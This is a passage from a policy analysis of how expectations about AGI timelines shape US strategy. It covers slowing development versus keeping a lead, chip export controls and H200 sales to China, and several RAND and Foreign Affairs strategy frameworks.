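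Bauschard has a different reason to doubt that the United States should widen its lead before slowing down. He argues that a very large lead might tempt China to move against Taiwan or sabotage American AI while it thought it still could. Katzke and Futerman describe the same danger. A lead meant to allow time for safety could therefore also make a war more likely.

The argument against slowing down is that the United States would give up a valuable lead. In a very fast takeoff, a six-month lead could make the leader 64 times as capable as its rival, but a country that had already used up its lead would not have this advantage. Slowing down would also delay any benefits of better AI for people in every country, including new medicines. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, stress these drawbacks and say that nobody should take slowing AI down lightly. They still want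 the government to prepare now, with policies that would do little harm if the dangers turned out to be smaller than feared. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies have asked for similar preparations.

The fear of wasting a lead is most justified if takeoff will be fast. But a fast takeoff would also leave developers the least time to notice that they were losing control, so it strengthens the case for caution too. If takeoff is slow, a lead of a few months is worth less, so developers give up less by slowing down. In both cases, developers deciding whether to slow down need to estimate how much safer the extra months would make the AI, as well as the size of their lead.

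AI companies face the same choice. OpenAI's rules, for example, let it relax its safeguards if a competitor does. Anthropic had gone further than most by promising to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

A reasonable argument for Anthropic's change is that a company that stops while its rivals carry on may lose its influence over how they build AI without making anyone safer. But Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Unless a few months count as a significant lead, the condition for a pause will seldom hold, and it is least likely to hold in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to take risks. Since changing the policy, Anthropic has held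 back its Mythos models, a decision that Amodei says "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", and put off training the next one by six weeks. Both decisions show that it will give up some time voluntarily, but the old promise would have required it to stop for as long as the safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did.

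## How different expectations lead to different strategies

The right strategy for a country depends on what its government expects from AI. The country could extend its lead, use that lead to make time for safety work, or focus on another concern. The date when transformative AI is expected matters because it determines which measures have time to work.

Suppose a chip factory takes five years to build, and a government is deciding whether to pay for one. If construction starts in January 2027, the factory opens in January 2032. That is three years too late to affect who builds AGI first if AGI arrives at the end of 2028. The factory would supply chips for one year before AGI if AGI arrives at the end of 2032, and for 19 years if it arrives at the end of 2050. A government that was sure of 2028 would spend its money on measures that work within months, such as catching chip smugglers and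 protecting models from theft. If it was sure of 2050 instead, it would build the factory, and would probably care more about schools and power stations than about catching smugglers this year.

If AGI arrives in 2028, a chip factory that opens later is worthless only if the contest between countries ends when AGI arrives. If companies and armies need decades to put AGI to use, a country will want more chips after 2028 than before, because it will have much more AI to run. People who dismiss slow measures because AGI is close are usually also assuming that a short lead is decisive.

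Waiting for a clearer forecast also has a downside. If the government waits until January 2029 to see whether AGI arrives in 2028, the factory opens in January 2034. The delay makes no difference to the race if AGI does arrive in 2028. If AGI arrives in 2050, the country loses two of the 19 years of chips it would have had. If AGI arrives in 2032, it loses its only year of chips.

How easily rivals can copy a breakthrough affects strategy as much as when it happens. If the first mover keeps its advantage, denying rivals chips, models and know-how is worthwhile. If rivals can copy everything within months, denial achieves little, and a government gains more by using AI widely and protecting itself against other people's AI. Strategy also depends on what someone hopes to avoid. AI Futures' *AI 2040* recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, even though its forecasters, who also wrote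 *AI 2027*, have dates for transformative AI that are among the earliest.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman propose a way to plan without settling on one forecast in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay that the website Kritik Bakis has reposted. Sullivan was Biden's national security adviser, and Feldman is a law student who used to build AI systems for the government. They think confident arguments about AI policy depend on hidden answers to three questions:

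- Will AI reach superintelligence, or will progress level off for a long time, leaving AI that is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others?
- Can rivals copy breakthroughs quickly, or is catching up slow and expensive?
- Is China racing for the frontier, or is it concentrating on using AI and copying American advances later?

With two possible answers to each question, there are 2 × 2 × 2, or eight, possible worlds.

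| Superintelligence? | Copying | China | Policy that Sullivan and Feldman favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project; enforce the strictest possible export controls; seek mutual restraint |
| Yes | Hard | Not racing | Protect the frontier companies, slow down enough for safety, and share access with allies |
| Yes | Easy | Racing | Keep up with the frontier, but concentrate on defenses against AI-enabled attacks |
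| Yes | Easy | Not racing | Consider holding back; use any brief lead to build defenses and safeguards |
| No | Hard | Racing | Fund research and manufacturing for the long term; keep export controls; spread American AI |
| No | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for safety, medicine and education |
| No | Easy | Racing | Spread American AI abroad quickly, perhaps by opening up safe models |
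| No | Easy | Not racing | Let expected revenue guide investment, and make American systems the world's default |

The right export controls depend heavily on the answers. If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would make controls as tight as can be enforced. If there is no superintelligence and copying is easy, they expect controls to bring little benefit and think they might even help China spread its own systems. If copying is easy because China can make good chips itself, chip controls are almost useless, but if China is catching up through theft or distillation, they can still delay its progress. Sullivan's 2022 goal of "as large a lead as possible" suits some of these scenarios much better than others.

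Sullivan and Feldman advise a government to choose the world it thinks most likely and check whether each policy makes sense there. They say it should then consider what the policy would do in the most dangerous worlds, and favor measures that work in several worlds or that it can reverse. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the odds of each world were changing. That may be hard from outside the frontier labs, which, as Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power*, hold most of the knowledge about what new models can and can't do.

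The framework helps expose assumptions, but it would be a mistake to treat its three questions as independent. Sullivan and Feldman themselves expect that China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. The two worlds with superintelligence and a China that holds back might therefore end just when the American lead became most valuable. A planner who treated the questions as independent and gave each even odds would assign those two worlds a combined chance of 25 percent, and would count on the United States having far more time alone at the frontier than it was likely to get.

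The framework also doesn't account for when superintelligence arrives. It puts a race that ends in 2028 in the same world as one that ends in 2045, although only the later date leaves time to build the chip factory. It doesn't distinguish controllable from uncontrollable superintelligence either. Sullivan and Feldman suggest adding that question once superintelligence is clearly within reach, but by then a government might already have started the crash program, which makes little sense if nobody can control the result.

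### Selling Nvidia's chips to China

American policy on selling advanced chips to China has shifted repeatedly within a year, and much of the disagreement stems from different expectations about when transformative AI will arrive. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Under a rule published in January 2026, officials review each application individually instead of normally refusing it, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). China can receive at most half as many of these chips as American customers do, an independent tester in the United States has to check them, and the government collects a 25 percent tariff. The H200 can train modern models but is two generations old, and the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips are still off limits.

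Almost no H200 chips reached China at first. By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any (Reuters, *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, a figure that includes other chips of the same generation. On November 17, Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping them and didn't say why (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

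In early December 2026, American rules still allow H200 sales, but Nvidia isn't selling any. Congress may soon restrict sales further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders in both chambers have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes the bills. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block licenses for advanced chips, the Chip Security Act would require location tracking, and the Match Act would press allies to stop servicing China's chipmaking machines.

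American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, for possible chip smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The case bears on whether the United States can enforce its chip export controls, but not on when AGI will arrive.

Huang argues that a complete ban would push China to build up its own chip industry, while sales would keep it dependent on American technology (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026)). His company, Nvidia, stands to gain from those sales, but some officials seem to have reached a similar view. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that they hoped selling China the H200 would slow its progress toward self-sufficiency, and that withholding newer chips would preserve the American lead.

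The sales would reduce the American lead. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same raw speed, so 750,000 of them, the most that ten companies could buy, would add about 27 percent to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute. By the rough rule of 3.25 months per doubling of compute, this would shorten the lead by about 1.1 months. The effect on a single company could be larger. Another 75,000 chips would have given DeepSeek two and a half times its reported 50,000, a gain of more than four months by the same rule.

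If AGI arrives at the end of 2028, China would have the chips when they mattered most, and Huang's promised weakening of the Chinese chip industry would come too late. Selling would then be almost all downside, though the harm would be small if rivals can easily copy breakthroughs anyway and serious if a few months could be decisive. Someone who expected AGI in 2028 would also value measures that take effect immediately. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in other countries. Tencent's president said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

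If AGI arrives in 2050, the H200s will be obsolete long before then, but the strength of China's chip industry could matter enormously. Huang's argument is strongest in this case, but it still requires China to let itself become dependent, and so far China hasn't. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told senators in the spring that Beijing was holding back purchases to keep companies investing in Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware reported that regulators had also considered making importers show that they were buying from Chinese suppliers. If Beijing imports only what its own factories can't supply, it will get the computing power and still protect Huawei.

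Nvidia's return may also take little business from Huawei for now, since Huawei can make few chips and may already be able to sell all of them. Huang could reply that a protected market gives Huawei the money and experience to expand, and The Business Times considers this the best argument that supporters of a ban still have to answer. Amodei believes instead that selling chips to China would boost the country's chip industry. By Huang's account, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has already fallen from about 95 percent to almost nothing, so Huawei has had much of this protection for some time.

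A long timeline also makes controls on chipmaking equipment more important, because better machines would let Huawei make more and better chips. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that these controls were crucial to keeping America's technological edge. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 can therefore support selling chips to China while denying it the machines to make them, without contradiction.

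A date in the early 2030s is harder to plan for. Suppose that selling chips to China gives it 30 percent more compute through 2030 but weakens its chip industry, leaving it with 30 percent less afterwards. Selling is then a mistake if AGI arrives by 2030 and a good idea if it arrives later. If wrongly selling and wrongly refusing would be equally bad, the government should sell whenever it thinks the later date more likely. If wrongly selling would be three times as bad, it should sell only if it puts the chance of AGI by 2030 below 25 percent. Both 30 percent figures are invented, and the later benefit could be zero if Beijing protects Huawei whatever the United States does. In that case, no date would justify the sales on security grounds.

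Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive gives the government some reason to wait, because it can approve a chip sale later but can't recall chips once Nvidia has delivered them. Refusal isn't completely reversible either, since Huawei would keep any customers it had won in the meantime. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. If it became law this month, the ban would last until at least the middle of 2028. That would cover the dates in some of the earliest forecasts, and Congress could then reconsider, which would be less risky than basing a permanent law on a single forecast.

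These strategies all assume that export controls work. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) cites a congressional committee's finding that the administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies in six months. Some were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms. It also cites a Reuters report that a blacklisted university with close ties to China's armed forces bought H200s in October. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in Chinese models suggesting that developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If they did, refusing to sell chips achieves less than it appears to, however soon transformative AI arrives, and enforcement may matter more than which chips are banned.

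### RAND's Rideout

Several researchers have tried to design strategies that don't depend on a correct forecast. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compared six broad strategies to find "no-regret" steps, which are worth taking however AI turns out. Other RAND researchers have since proposed complete strategies for an uncertain future.

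*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI. It proposes that the country make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, so that neither side has much to gain from attacking. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast about the paper, Frelinger and Mueller compare AI progress to taking a boat through rapids, where the current sets most of the pace, nobody has a map, and staying upright matters more than speed.

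The name comes from nuclear strategy, where riding out an attack meant surviving it without having to respond immediately. In the 1950s, both superpowers feared a surprise attack that would disarm them. By the late 1960s, each had a secure second-strike capability, so a leader in a crisis could wait. Frelinger and Mueller want AI competition to become similarly forgiving. Hendrycks and colleagues' plan, by contrast, works only if AI projects stay vulnerable to sabotage.

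Frelinger and Mueller's strategy is meant to prepare a country for a long and uneven transition, not to win the race or slow it down. If a short lead can be decisive, a country that followed this strategy could find its defenses useless against superintelligence. The nuclear comparison would also be weaker in that case, because a missile submarine remained dangerous for decades, while new AI might overcome a defense within months. If governments can control the pace better than Frelinger and Mueller think, the United States would be giving up a chance to slow dangerous development. The strategy also does less about AI that escapes its developers' control, because it focuses on conflict between countries.

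### Freedom of Action

RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, from September, is broader. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes it. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which has its own views on the subject. The paper recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy, which means spending money now so that the United States can choose among very different policies later. It describes seven of them:

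- **Dominance:** the United States leads and suppresses other countries' programs.
- **Co-development:** a group of countries that includes China builds safe superintelligence together, with pooled compute and inspections.
- **Preparedness:** developers accept voluntary commitments, gradual releases and independent tests, while the country gets ready to recover from accidents.
- **Moratorium:** all countries stop AI development above agreed thresholds, and can check that the others have done so.
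- **Deterrence:** the United States stops its own most advanced work and prevents other countries from doing theirs, by destroying their programs if necessary.
- **Continuity of society:** if everything else fails, the United States builds scattered, self-sufficient settlements that might survive.
- **Acceleration:** companies develop AI as fast as they can, and competition is supposed to make it safe because customers want products that work.

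The choice of strategy depends on five uncertainties. Dominance works only if one country can gain a decisive advantage. A moratorium works only if countries can cooperate to restrain themselves, and deterrence works only if one country can suppress another's program. The other two uncertainties are how close dangerous AI is and whether people can live safely alongside it. Sullivan and Feldman's three questions mostly leave out these uncertainties, so a government could answer all three correctly and still choose a disastrous policy.

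The United States would keep its options open by investing in AI safety, building the means to monitor frontier AI at home and abroad, developing technology for checking compliance with agreements, and overhauling its security agencies. It would also prepare emergency plans and help people understand AI better. Some of this builds on earlier work. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can benefit from advanced AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives and rival powers remain reasonably stable.

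Clark thinks keeping every option open would cost a lot of money. If AI levels off soon, much of that money will have paid for emergency plans and inspection technology that nobody needed. More seriously, pursuing some options can close off others. To keep dominance available, the United States would have to stay well ahead and keep its best work secret. China might then conclude that it had to race, which would make a moratorium or joint development much harder. Waiting can also eliminate options. A global halt is easier to negotiate while few countries can build frontier models, so a government that waited for more evidence could find that only the harsher policies were left. The strategy is therefore less safe than it sounds, and the government would eventually have to decide which options it was willing to lose.

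### The case for a marathon

Other researchers think the United States is focusing on the wrong AI race. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* proposes an "AI diffusion marathon" instead of a sprint to AGI. CNAS's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) likewise expects the countries that learn to use AI widely to benefit most in the long term, regardless of who has the best model. It recommends better education and job training, more modern institutions, and a national plan that involves the public.

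*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. AI agents make such systems more complex and much faster. Jackson therefore thinks countries should try to maximize the benefits of AI minus the harm from its accidents and misuse.

Suppose one country gets advanced AI a year before another. AI is worth 100 a year to each, but accidents and misuse reduce that by 40 for the early country and by only 20 for the later one. After four years, the early country has gained 4 × 60, or 240. The later one has gained 3 × 80, also 240, in only three years of having AI, and it is ahead from then on. These numbers only illustrate Jackson's point, which depends on the early country not using its lead to hold the other back. If each year's gains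 also made the next year's larger, the later country would need a much bigger advantage in safety to catch up.

The marathon strategy would be a serious mistake if a short lead proved decisive, because a country that had neglected the frontier might never get to use its well-trained workforce. Rapid adoption can also do harm if AI is unreliable, since more hospitals, banks and power stations would depend on it when something went wrong. The resilience Jackson emphasizes reduces that danger, but building it may also slow adoption. If AI progress levels off, however, the marathon strategy wastes less than the others, since a country can benefit from using the AI it already has.

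### Measures the strategies share

The three strategies overlap most clearly on resilience, the ability to withstand a shock from AI and recover. Frelinger and Mueller want to keep a rival from disrupting America's AI industry, Clark includes emergency planning and preparing society for disruption in Freedom of Action, and Jackson treats resilience as a source of national advantage. All three also require institutions that can adapt quickly, such as armies that face new weapons and schools whose students face a different job market. Sullivan and Feldman likewise list managing risks among the few priorities that hold in most of their eight worlds.

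The agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because most of these proposals come from RAND and draw on some of the same ideas. People may also agree on resilience because it lets them avoid harder questions. A government can improve its hospitals' backup systems without deciding whether to sell chips to China or slow down its own companies. Resilience would also be little help against a rival with a decisive advantage, or against superintelligence that nobody could control.

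Resilience is a better investment than most measures when nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Some parts of it work quickly. A power company can practice running its grid by hand within a few months, and that practice would be useful in 2028 and still useful in 2050. It would also help against ordinary hackers and storms, as well as AI. Other parts take much longer. A country that wants a generation of workers who understand AI has to start with children who will finish school in the late 2030s. A government with limited money still has to choose between the two, and a high chance of AGI by 2030 is a reason to pay for the drills first.
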